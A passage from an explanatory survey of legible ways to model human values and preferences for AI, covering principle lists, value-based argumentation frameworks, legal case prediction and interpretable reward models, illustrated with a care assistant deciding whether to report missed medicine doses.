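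The researchers then tested how accurately a language model could predict people's choices using the list. They used 65 pairs from AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, to write the principles and another 65 to test them. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, predicted 68.5% of choices correctly with the principles and 72.6% when asked only which answer was better. Its judgments already matched most of the annotators' preferences, so a short list could add little and may have interfered with those judgments.

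To test whether the list had any influence, the researchers reversed every choice in the data and wrote new principles. GPT-4o predicted 26.9% of choices without the list and 66.4% with it, so the list did change its behaviour. A larger test with 324 pairs gave a smaller gain, from 33.8% to 61.5%. These gains don't show that the principles captured anything subtle, because always picking the answer GPT-4o preferred less would have scored 72.3% in the smaller test.

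The lists also helped find flaws in the data. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, the researchers tested a preference for the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It was relevant to 97% of the pairs of answers and matched people's choices in 57% of those. On AlpacaEval, a preference for numbered lists matched 73% of the choices where it applied. Few people would name length or numbering among their values, but a reward model trained on this data could learn to favor both. A developer who reads the principles can rebalance the data before training.

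### What made the richer lists predict better

Value profiles did far better than Schwartz rankings, but their task was easier. Sorensen and colleagues inferred each profile from the same kind of ratings it later had to predict, so a profile drawn from hate speech ratings could mention profanity and stereotypes. The Re3Culture questionnaires, by contrast, asked about life in general.

Still, the context in a richer list probably helps. "Respect his privacy unless the missed dose could do serious harm" fits all four medicine cases, which no ranking of privacy and safety can do. Comparing predictions from the same list with and without its conditions would isolate their effect.

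Sorensen and colleagues replaced each person's own profile with the best match from a set of eight. On the opinion survey, the shared profiles kept 77% of the usable information, slightly more than the individual profiles did. On the hate speech dataset, they kept 46%, compared with 76% for individual profiles. A few broad types may be enough to describe political opinions, but judgments about what is hateful seem to be more personal.

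Much of the accuracy, though, came from the decoder, the language model that reads the list. On hate speech, always guessing the most common rating would be right 55.4% of the time. The decoder reached 70.5% from the question alone, and 74.8% with a profile. More than three quarters of the improvement over guessing therefore came from what the decoder had learned about the questions and how people usually rate them, which a person reading the profile can't see. On the opinion survey, the share was about 60%.

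The predictive accuracy of the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI also depends on which model uses them. When Findeis and colleagues gave their best list for the reversed choices to different models, GPT-4o predicted 70.0% of the choices correctly and Claude 3 Opus predicted 58.9%.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence in detail in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They point out that a list of principles isn't yet a rule for making decisions, because somebody or something has to choose when "be concise" favours one answer and "be thorough" favours the other. The original method leaves that choice to a language model, which can rely on its own preferences.

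The researchers used three datasets and six language models to compare that approach with methods a person could follow. With the original principles, a language model that read the whole list predicted 64.5% of choices. A simple majority vote among the principles predicted 60.7%, and the two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. A fixed ranking, in which the most accurate relevant principle decides each case, predicted 60.1%.

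Better principles narrowed the gap. The researchers discarded weak candidates early and had a language model rewrite mediocre ones using examples of their successes and failures. The majority vote, which combines the principles in a readable way, then reached 64.6% accuracy, against 65.5% for the language model with the whole list. The two methods still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs.

A decision tree, which combines principles through a series of yes-or-no questions, reached only 62.3% accuracy, though it might look even easier to read. The researchers explain that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to exactly reproduce a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd. For 31 principles, that is at least 32,768 endpoints. A tree small enough to read can use only a few principles in each case, so it behaves more like a ranking than a vote.

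Even with a majority vote, a language model has to decide which answer each principle favours. When two different models both judged a principle relevant, they chose the same favoured answer only about 73% of the time. When a single model repeated the task, its choices matched 80.5% of the time, so random variation explains some of the disagreement but not all of it, and rewriting the principles hardly helped.

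Two care assistants could therefore share the rule about serious harm and act differently. One might count a missed antidepressant as serious harm and phone the daughter, while the other keeps silent. The patient can't tell from the rule which assistant he has. Clifford and colleagues suggest looking for cases where the decision changes with the model or the method of combining principles, and having people resolve them. Here, a developer would ask the patient about the antidepressant and add his answer to the list.

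## Arguments ranked by the values they serve

A fixed ranking of privacy and safety gets only two of the four medicine cases right. Value-based argumentation keeps the same ranking in every case but adds a set of arguments. Different arguments apply in different cases, so the same person can favor privacy in one case but not in the next.

### Arguments and attacks

The theory builds on the *argumentation framework*, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung defined in 1995 as a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩. AR is a set of arguments, and "attacks" records which argument attacks which. The framework leaves out the arguments' content, so one can draw it as dots joined by arrows.

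A set of arguments *defends* an argument if, for each of that argument's attackers, some member of the set attacks the attacker. The set is *admissible* if its members don't attack one another and it defends every one of them. An admissible set is a *preferred extension* if no larger admissible set contains it, and it represents a position that someone could consistently hold.

Suppose the care assistant considers only two arguments, "tell the daughter, because he missed a dose" and "keep silent, because he asked for privacy". Each attacks the other and so defends itself. This framework has two preferred extensions, one for telling and one for silence, and gives no grounds for choosing between them.

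Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* added values as grounds for preferring one argument to another. In its example, two people debate income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other objects that enterprise deserves a reward. Each can accept that the other has a point and still keep their own position, because they rank equality and enterprise differently.

His framework, ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, valpref⟩, has three extra parts. V is a set of values, val maps each argument to the value it serves, and valpref records which values someone prefers to which. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, follow the usual practice of calling one complete ranking of the values an *audience*. The audience decides which attacks succeed:

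A *defeats* B if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

An attack between two arguments that serve the same value always succeeds. To find the accepted arguments, a program accepts every argument that no other argument defeats, rejects the arguments those defeat, and repeats with the rest. For a given ranking of values, this produces exactly one preferred extension, provided there is no loop of attacks among arguments that all serve the same value.

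### The four medicine cases

The care assistant needs only three arguments:

| Argument | Value | Attacks | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter, because he missed a dose | Safety | Keep silent | All four cases |
| Keep silent, because he asked for privacy | Privacy | Tell | All four cases |
| His life is at risk | Life | Keep silent | Insulin, heart medicine |

Suppose the person who judged the cases ranks life above privacy and privacy above safety. For the vitamins and the antidepressant, only the arguments "tell" and "keep silent" apply. Because privacy ranks above safety, the attack on "keep silent" fails and the attack on "tell" succeeds, so the assistant keeps silent.

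For the insulin and the heart medicine, "his life is at risk" also attacks "keep silent", and this attack succeeds because life ranks above privacy. With "keep silent" defeated, nothing defeats "tell". The assistant phones the daughter and can explain that his life was at risk and that this person puts life above privacy.

Three values allow six rankings, and only one of them matches all four judgements:

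| Ranking | Vitamins, antidepressant | Insulin, heart medicine |
|---|---|---|
| **Life, privacy, safety** | **Keep silent** | **Tell** |
| Privacy, life, safety | Keep silent | Keep silent |
| Privacy, safety, life | Keep silent | Keep silent |
| Life, safety, privacy | Tell | Tell |
| Safety, life, privacy | Tell | Tell |
| Safety, privacy, life | Tell | Tell |

Three rankings fit the two "keep silent" judgements and four fit the two "tell" judgements, but only one fits all four judgements. Choices often leave more than one possible ranking. Lisowski and colleagues point out that several rankings can justify the same set of successful attacks. If the framework had a fourth value, such as thrift, and no argument about thrift ever clashed with the others, thrift could go anywhere in the order. Four rankings would then fit the choices, and more choices of the same kind would not narrow them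 down.

The result also depends on whoever drew up the table of arguments. That person decided, for example, that "his life is at risk" applies at a risk of 7 but not at a risk of 3. A weighted sum stores that threshold in its weights, whereas here it is a condition on one argument. The ranking is only part of the value model, because much of the judgement lies in deciding when each argument applies.

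### Arguments that stand under every ranking

Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if it is accepted under every ranking of the values, *subjectively acceptable* if only under some, and *indefensible* if under none. In the insulin case, "his life is at risk" is objectively acceptable because nothing attacks it. "Tell" is accepted under four of the six rankings and "keep silent" under two, so both are subjectively acceptable. An assistant that doesn't yet know its user's ranking could safely rely on objectively acceptable arguments.

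Some arguments are objectively acceptable even though others attack them. Bench-Capon shows this with a case from legal philosophy. Hal, who has diabetes, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He runs to the house of Carla, who also has diabetes, finds her out, and takes some of hers. Six arguments bear on whether he was justified:

| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | A person may use another's property to save a life | Life | d, f |
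| b | Hal must compensate Carla | Property | a, e |
| c | Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay | Life | b |
| d | Poverty is no defence against theft | Property | c |
| e | Hal is putting Carla's life in danger | Life | a |
| f | Nobody may save their own life by endangering another's | Life | c |

Arguments b, d and f are accepted whether life or property ranks higher, while e is accepted only if life does. So Hal must compensate Carla under either ranking.

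Suppose Carla is a pharmacist and doesn't need insulin herself. Argument e no longer applies, and the conclusion now depends on which value comes first. Someone who puts life first accepts a and c, so Hal owes nothing if he can't pay. Someone who puts property first still accepts b, d and f. Bench-Capon then adds three more arguments: other diabetics may depend on Carla's stock, she has plenty, and Hal couldn't have known that. With these included, Hal must pay under either ranking, as before.

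"Objectively acceptable" therefore means acceptable under every ranking *given these arguments*. A single missing argument can turn a matter of personal values into a settled question, or the reverse. Bench-Capon explains which argument a debater should attack, and with which kind of value, to give a conclusion the status the debater wants. Whoever writes the arguments for an AI system could use the same method without leaving any sign of it in the ranking.

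### Learning a ranking from choices and explanations

A system could learn a person's ranking of values by trying every order and keeping those that match the person's choices, as in the medicine example. When people also explain their choices, the system can use the explanations too. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to combine choices and explanations. It doesn't build argument frameworks, but a ranking learned this way could serve as the audience in one.

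The data came from a consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving it to the market, and 876 of them explained at least one choice. Annotators labelled the values in each explanation, and the researchers kept the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

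The simplest method uses only the points that a participant assigned to the policies. A table lists which values are relevant to each policy, and each value's score is the total points for the policies it is relevant to. In the researchers' worked example, cost-effectiveness gets 100 points, cooperation 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30. But the table lists cost-effectiveness as relevant to every policy, so it always ranks first or ties for first.

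Explanations can correct this. Suppose the same participant gave 30 points to leaving energy to the market and mentioned only leadership as the reason. One of the methods treats this as a conflict, because cost-effectiveness and cooperation rank above leadership but the participant named neither. It therefore stops counting those 30 points towards cost-effectiveness, which falls to 70, and cooperation, which falls to 50. Leadership now ranks ahead of cooperation.

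To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. A combination of three methods that use explanations agreed with the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the points alone did. This comparison used only the 122 of 269 shared judgements (45%) on which the evaluators agreed with each other. The researchers also chose pairs of values that their methods ranked differently, so the ratio would probably be smaller for ordinary pairs. Explanations alone did nearly as well as the combination. The test measures agreement with outside readers, and Liscio and colleagues didn't check whether the rankings predict new choices.

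Their approach rests on a philosophical view that people who value something will treat it as a reason when they deliberate, and so should mention it in their explanations. But people often leave reasons out, and a program can misread the ones they give. The researchers therefore proposed that the system find the participants whose choices imply a ranking most different from the one their explanations imply, and ask them whether it had understood their explanations correctly.

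In a simulation that used the stored annotations as answers, this strategy did no better than picking participants at random. It tended to select people who had written very little. Their explanations produced rankings full of ties, which looked very different from the rankings based on their points even without a real conflict. The idea may still be sound for a care assistant, which has one user and can ask about a specific case. If he says "tell her" about the antidepressant but explains that his privacy matters most, the assistant has good reason to ask what he meant.

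A group may reach a decision that no ranking of values can explain, even when each member has a ranking. Suppose three residents of a care home rank the same three values from highest to lowest. The first resident's order is life, privacy, safety; the second's is privacy, safety, life; and the third's is safety, life, privacy. A majority then puts life above privacy, privacy above safety, and safety above life. If the residents vote separately on which attacks succeed, the result can be a framework that no ranking would produce. Lisowski and colleagues prove that this can happen under any voting rule with certain natural properties.

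### Predicting court cases from arguments

Grabmair (2016), in *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes*, tested how well a program can predict decisions by arguing about values. His program, VJAP, predicts who wins lawsuits over stolen trade secrets. Legal experts had described each case with some of 26 standard facts, such as whether the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement. VJAP links these facts to four values: the owner's property, confidentiality, fair competition and the public's use of public information. It then works in four steps:

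1. It divides the claim into the issues that the law requires, such as whether the owner tried to keep the information secret.
2. For each contested issue, it argues that the facts on one side outweigh those on the other because of their effects on the values.
3. It looks for an earlier case with the same trade-off, then argues about how similar the two cases are.
4. It calculates its confidence in each argument and passes these numbers up the graph. If confidence in the claim as a whole exceeds 0.5, it predicts a win for the plaintiff.

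In one case, the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement, but the plaintiff had revealed the information during negotiations. VJAP generated an argument that the agreement mattered more because it protected the plaintiff's property and confidentiality, and supported it with an earlier case that involved the same trade-off and was decided for the plaintiff.

VJAP has 55 weights for the effects of particular facts on particular values, rather than a ranking of the values. It learns the weights by changing one at random in each round and keeping the change if its predictions on the training cases are at least as accurate as before. Occasionally it keeps a change that makes them less accurate, so that it doesn't settle too early on a poor set of weights. Grabmair had also tried giving each value a general weight, but this made no noticeable difference to the predictions. Because he had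 so little data, he dropped these general weights for practical reasons, but he still considers them relevant to legal reasoning.

He tested the program on 121 cases, first by holding out one case at a time and then by dividing the cases into five groups:

| Method | One case held out | Five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the plaintiff | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| VJAP without precedents | 71.1% | 71.5% |
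| VJAP, any precedent | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| VJAP, earlier precedents only | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| Plain weighted sum of the same effects | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Decision tree | 77.7% | 83.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Naive Bayes is a simple statistical method that treats each fact as separate evidence. In the five-group test, the best version of VJAP trailed Naive Bayes by three points, or about four cases. VJAP captured 87% of the attainable signal if chance is defined as always predicting the plaintiff.

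Grabmair warned against reading much into these differences and ran no significance tests. The earlier researchers who assembled the collection chose cases to cover the legal issues, not at random, and five groups are too few for a meaningful statistical comparison. The 87% is also a favorable figure because it comes from the best of several versions of VJAP. The experiment compared VJAP only with simple methods, so it can't show how far VJAP would fall behind a strong neural network with more data.

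The argument graph helped explain the program's mistakes. In a case from 1958, the plaintiff could win only if two facts in its favour outweighed two issues that clearly favoured the defendant. VJAP could have made that argument, but no earlier case in the collection was similar enough to support it, so VJAP predicted the wrong winner. In a case from 1953, the plaintiff won solely because the defendant had used deception. A weight high enough to predict this correctly might have caused errors in other cases. A reader can trace each failure to a particular argument. However, Grabmair didn't check whether VJAP's arguments match the reasons the judges gave, and he expected that they often wouldn't.

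### Arguments written by language models

VJAP depends on a lawyer's careful model of one small area of law. Language models can write arguments about almost anything, and since 2025 several groups have used them to build argument graphs. These graphs mostly use numerical strengths instead of ranked values, so they can be used to test whether readable arguments predict well, but not whether value rankings do.

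In such a graph, the claim and every argument start with a strength between 0 and 1. Other arguments can support as well as attack. One common rule, called DF-QuAD, combines supporters with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on into a total of 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, and does the same for attackers. If the claim starts at b, total support is s and total attack is a, its final strength is:

- b + (1 − b)(s − a) when support is stronger
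- b − b(a − s) when attack is stronger

Suppose "tell the daughter" starts at 0.5 and the request for privacy attacks it with a strength of 0.6. In the insulin case, the danger supports telling with a strength of 0.8, so the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6. In the vitamin case, the danger has a strength of 0.2, so the result is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.5, the assistant tells the daughter in the insulin case but not in the vitamin case. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the strengths come from a language model, and nobody can see how it arrived at 0.6 for privacy.

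*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compares this approach with simply asking a language model. Its 2,186 questions, such as whether a reply changed someone's mind or which side won over more of the audience, come from six sets of debates. An earlier method, ArgLLM, has a language model write arguments for and against a claim. The paper's method, Qnt-Arg, has it write arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate.

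| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM | 65.7% |
| Asking the language model directly | 74.4% |
| Qnt-Arg, claim starts at 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Decision model alone | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, claim starts at the decision model's estimate | 78.4% |

The decision model is a separate AI system that returns a probability for each possible answer. Qnt-Arg performs best when the claim starts at this probability, so its lead over direct prompting comes mostly from a number whose derivation nobody can read. When the claim starts at a neutral value, Qnt-Arg does about as well as direct prompting, which is still a respectable result for a readable method and much better than ArgLLM's.

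When the calculation started from the decision model's estimate, the arguments added 1.4 points overall and helped most where the model was unsure. Where the model was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Combining the arguments with explicit arithmetic also worked better than having a language model weigh them. When Han and colleagues gave a language model the complete graph with all its strengths and asked it to decide, its accuracy was 75.1%.

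Their method for checking facts comes closer to a value ranking. It treats each piece of evidence as an argument, and when two pieces conflict, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. The program then shows a language model which pieces survive. With ten pieces of evidence per question, the method raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3% on one dataset but lowered it from 83.0% to 82.0% on another. In 73% to 94% of questions, depending on the dataset, every piece of evidence survived, so the framework added no information.

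A graph can also cover a whole type of decision, so nobody has to build a new one for each case. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, did this for treatments of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Their system, ArgEval, reads clinical guidelines and builds one graph for each of nine treatments. Every argument has a condition, such as one on the patient's age. For a new patient, a language model only extracts the relevant facts, and the program removes the arguments that don't apply.

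The researchers tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients, whose correct answers came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best of its 16 versions matched 88.2% of the answers, while asking the same language model directly matched 86.3%. The worst version matched only 44.3%. An error in a shared graph affects every patient it applies to, so small differences in how the language model builds the graph can greatly affect accuracy.

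### Who writes the arguments

Someone has to decide which arguments exist, what each one attacks and which value it serves. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) analyses a dispute in which a customer demands that his bank refund an unauthorised payment. It ranks the values by what courts usually prioritise, with customer protection first. The bank can argue that the customer was careless with his login details, but this argument serves "due diligence", so it can't defeat any argument that serves customer protection.

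Bench-Capon, by contrast, lets purely factual arguments defeat any other, whatever value it serves. If the modeller had entered the customer's carelessness as a plain fact, its attacks would have succeeded, which could have settled the case without any change to the ranking. Lisowski and colleagues likewise assume that everyone agrees on the arguments and on the value each one serves. They admit this is restrictive, since people in real disputes often disagree about both.

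Building the argument graph with a language model saves labour but gives the user more to check. ArgLLM allows each argument at most one supporter and one attacker, so a full graph with two levels below the claim has seven arguments, counting the claim. Three levels give 15 and four give 31. Qnt-Arg produces 1 + (2D − 1)N nodes for N speakers and D levels, so a debate with eight speakers has nine nodes at one level and 25 at two. The second level raised accuracy by only 0.09 points. Dejl and colleagues stopped ArgEval at two levels, partly to limit the burden on its users. They also reduced the 179 treatments that the language model had found in the guidelines to nine.

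The number of possible rankings grows even faster than graphs do. Three values can be ranked in six ways, and Schwartz's ten in more than 3.6 million. A person can read one ranking of ten values but can't go through all the others to see which conclusions depend on the ranking chosen. Bench-Capon's shortcuts for finding objectively acceptable arguments work fully only when there are two values.

### Contesting a single argument

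An incomplete graph may still be easier to correct than other value models, because a person can challenge one argument without changing the rest. Suppose the patient's doctor tells him that missing one dose of his heart medicine is harmless. He can ask the assistant to remove "his life is at risk" from that case. "Keep silent" then prevails there, but the ranking stays the same, so the assistant will still phone his daughter about the insulin. Giving privacy more points in a weighted sum could have changed both decisions.

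*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turned ArgLLM into an interactive system for this purpose. A correction there applies to one case, whereas a correction in ArgEval carries over to every later case that uses the same argument. To test this, the ArgEval researchers took a version with middling accuracy and examined one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. For a strong course of radiotherapy, the arguments against treating older patients were present but too weak, so they adjusted the strengths. For surgery, the program had not accounted for the tumour's location, which ruled out an operation, so they clarified two descriptions.

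These changes raised agreement with the correct answers across all 360 patients from 80.1% to 87.8%, about the same as asking the language model directly. The conditions were favourable, since the invented patients were all combinations of the same few characteristics and a correction for one was likely to suit many others. The researchers also knew the correct answers before they began, and they left testing whether doctors could spot and fix such errors themselves to future work.

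## Weighted sums of named features

An argument framework settles every clash by rank, so a small gain in a higher value can defeat a large gain in a lower one. A weighted sum lets values trade off against one another. It gives each option a score:

u = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f is a named feature of the option, such as the danger it averts. Each w is a weight, the number of points that one unit of the feature is worth to the person. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the difference between two options' scores into a probability.

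The care assistant can manage with two features, risk and privacy, to which the earlier insulin calculation gave weights of 0.5 and 2.5. If we double both weights, telling scores the risk and silence scores 5, so the difference is simply the risk minus 5:

| Medicine | Risk minus 5 | Probability of "tell" | Same, with the original weights | Person's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | −4 | 2% | 12% | Keep silent |
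| Antidepressant | −2 | 12% | 27% | Keep silent |
| Heart medicine | 2 | 88% | 73% | Tell |
| Insulin | 4 | 98% | 88% | Tell |

Both pairs of weights predict all four judgements but disagree about how sure the assistant should be, and four choices can't settle that.

Four choices also can't show whether risk or the length of the report explains them. A model that ignored risk and gave the option of telling 2 points for a long report and −2 for a short one would also get every case right, as would many mixtures of the two. Someone reading the weights can spot a mistaken reliance on report length only if it is one of the features. A developer therefore needs a good list of features, which can come from people, the data or a language model.

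### Features that people choose

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built an early example for chatbots, ArmoRM, which they describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They first trained a language model on data that rate answers separately on qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety. They then added a small neural network, called a gating network, that weights each quality according to the context. With 8 billion parameters, ArmoRM scored nearly as high as a 340-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, the main test of reward models at the time.

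On the harder RewardBench 2, released in 2025, ArmoRM scored 66.5. Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model of the same size, scored 71.8. The two models learned from different data, so the 5.3-point gap doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using named scores.

The gating network also makes ArmoRM less legible than a plain weighted sum. A person can list the scores and weights for any single answer, but a neural network sets new weights for each prompt, so there is no fixed list to inspect or correct. In a care assistant built this way, the weight on privacy might drop whenever a prompt mentions a hospital, and a person would have to compare the weights on many prompts to notice.

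*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompt-dependent weights but changed how the model learns its scores. The paper objected that ArmoRM had repeated some definitions, that its ratings were spread unevenly across datasets, and that nobody had evaluated the individual scores. The paper's model is a *concept bottleneck*, which means that it must compute the reward only from named scores. It has ten, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, honesty and safety. GPT-4o supplied the training labels by comparing pairs of answers on each of the ten.

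Collecting ten labels for every pair soon becomes expensive, so the program estimates how much each missing label would reduce its uncertainty and requests only the most informative ones. The concept scores became accurate faster this way than with random requests, while accuracy on the preferences stayed about the same.

The experiment can't show how much the bottleneck reduces predictive accuracy, though, because Laguna and colleagues constructed the preference labels as a linear combination of the same ten concepts. Nothing outside those concepts could influence a preference, whereas real people may care about other things. The scores also may not mean what their names suggest. The model learns concepts and preferences together, so its "honesty" score may come to carry other information that helps predict preferences. The researchers acknowledge that concept bottlenecks are prone to such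 leakage.

### Features found in the data

People who draw up a list in advance can include only what they think of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, find the features first and name them afterwards:

1. An embedding model converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that summarise its content. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's describes how the two differ.
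2. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each difference in terms of 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
3. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the program keeps only descriptions that match the feature better than chance. On average, about 20 of the 32 pass.
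4. A logistic regression estimates each feature's weight. It includes the difference in length, so that a general liking for long answers doesn't inflate the weights of other features.

The first three steps, which don't use people's choices, show which preferences a dataset could reveal. A feature can't receive a meaningful weight if the two answers never differ on it. In PRISM, which collected answers from 21 language models, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused. In Community Alignment, a newer dataset, a single model was instructed to express diverse values and wrote four answers to each prompt. Those answers differed more in substance.

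Some of the weights were large. On Chatbot Arena, an answer that refused the user's request was 31 points less likely to win than a comparable answer of the same length. Headings, lists and bold type added 19 points. Some weights changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes, for example, helped an answer on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

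A weight can also mislead. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues found examples of answers that brought up sustainability when the user had asked what to wear to a formal event or how to build a website. People seem to have disliked the digression. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices might penalise sustainability even in answers to questions about recycling.

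To see how much accuracy the named features lose, the researchers compared three models on five datasets. One was a reward model fine-tuned from a language model with 3 billion parameters, the second a logistic regression on all 1,536 numbers, and the third a logistic regression on the sparse features. The table gives their AUC, along with the sparse features' share of attainable signal when the reward model counts as the best available:

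| Dataset | Reward model | Embeddings | Sparse features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

The sparse features kept 84% of the embeddings' gain over chance. On average, their accuracy was 0.094 below the reward model's. Roughly two thirds of that loss (about 0.063) came from using the embeddings instead of the reward model, and one third (about 0.031) came from reducing the embeddings to a few features. The split varied a lot between datasets. On PRISM, nearly all of the loss came from the embeddings, while on Chatbot Arena the loss was very small and most of it came from the features.

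The two thirds mostly reflects differences between the embedding model and the reward model, rather than a loss from legibility. The embedding model was a general-purpose one, not trained to predict preferences, and it saw only the answers. The reward model also saw the prompt, and training adapted all of its text processing to the task. On HH-RLHF, adding terms that combine the prompt with the answer raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes part of the gap. The one third attributed to legibility may be slightly too low, because the regression appears to have used all 32 features, including those without a reliable description. Allowing 128 features did not improve the AUC.

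The method also found preferences that lists of principles had missed. Movva and colleagues compared their top ten features on each of five datasets with the top ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Of the 50 features, 43 made a statistically significant contribution to predicting people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles captured the dislike of refusals on Chatbot Arena.

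### Editing one feature at a time

That dislike of refusals is a safety problem. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one answer typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and people almost always chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 strongest cases and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and the other scores did not change significantly. Because the feature was named, the researchers could overrule this one preference and leave the rest of the data unchanged.

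A developer can also adapt a single weight to each user. In Community Alignment, annotators disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers started each person at the average weight and adjusted it using up to 16 of that person's conversations, which raised AUC by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, and the researchers accept that a dense personal model might achieve more. But a developer who adjusts only this formatting weight knows that the assistant isn't also adapting its politics to each user.

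### Sparse features inside a reward model

If most of the lost accuracy comes from using a general-purpose embedding, a natural remedy is to take the features from a network trained on preferences. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced SARM, which does something close to this. The researchers ran 50 million passages of ordinary text through a Llama-3 language model and used the numbers its middle layer produced to train a sparse autoencoder. They then discarded the layers above the middle one, attached the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, and gave each feature one weight. They trained the weights and the remaining layers of the language model on about 80,000 preference pairs, keeping the autoencoder fixed.

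SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Llama-8B, which was trained on the same preference data, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their model outperforms conventional reward models.

The comparison is not controlled. The rival scores come from a public leaderboard, so the models may differ in how their developers trained them as well as in whether they use sparse features. A fair test would put an ordinary dense output layer on the same half of Llama-3 and train it in the same way, but the paper does not include one. The closest test is a version that started training with random numbers in place of the pretrained autoencoder. It scored 68.4, which suggests that the pretrained features are useful but not that they beat a dense layer.

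The lead of 1.8 points is also small. In a smaller SARM, changing the number of features moved the score between 62.5 and 63.9 with no clear trend, so some differences of this size may be noise. When the researchers trained the autoencoder on individual words and word fragments instead of whole passages, the full-size model scored 71.5, just below Skywork. Sparse features can plausibly be used with very little loss of accuracy, which is more encouraging than the average result for Movva's method.

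SARM is harder to read than that method. Its stated settings give it 65,536 features, with 192 active for each answer, while the other method has 32 features, with four active. GPT-4o wrote the labels, and some look doubtful. For example, a feature labelled "ethical considerations" also responded to a stock line inviting the user to ask further questions. Still, individual weights can be useful even if the whole model has not been interpreted. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose, and other scores hardly changed.

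### Features proposed by a language model

A language model can also propose features by generating reasons for a choice. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro batches of preferred and rejected answers and asked for concepts that might explain the difference. After merging duplicates, they had the model mark which answer in each pair did better on each relevant concept. They then fit the weights using logistic regression, with a penalty that pushed many to zero. Some weights applied across all eight domains, which included food, travel and law, and others adjusted those shared weights for a single domain.

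With 2,800 training examples, this weighted sum predicted 65.5% or 66.0% of human preferences, depending on how Gemini scored the concepts. A Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned on the same examples reached 65.8%, and the best language model judge, which saw sample judgements in its prompt, reached 66.0%. Using the readable sum therefore caused no measurable loss of accuracy. A version that used only the concepts common to most domains, with the same weights in every domain, reached 62.3%, which suggests that much of the accuracy depends on letting priorities vary by domain.

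Most of these human preferences were upvotes on Reddit and Stack Overflow. Clarity, authority and confidence had large weights, while accuracy and factuality had none. Calderon and colleagues suggest that non-expert readers favour answers that sound knowledgeable because they can't check the content. A developer could see from these weights that training on upvotes might reward confident errors. As with written principles, though, a language model whose workings people can't read decides which answer is clearer.

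Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, also have a language model propose the features, but their program needs it only during preparation:

1. The program picks 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons to choose each option in a pair, phrased so that they could apply to other pairs.
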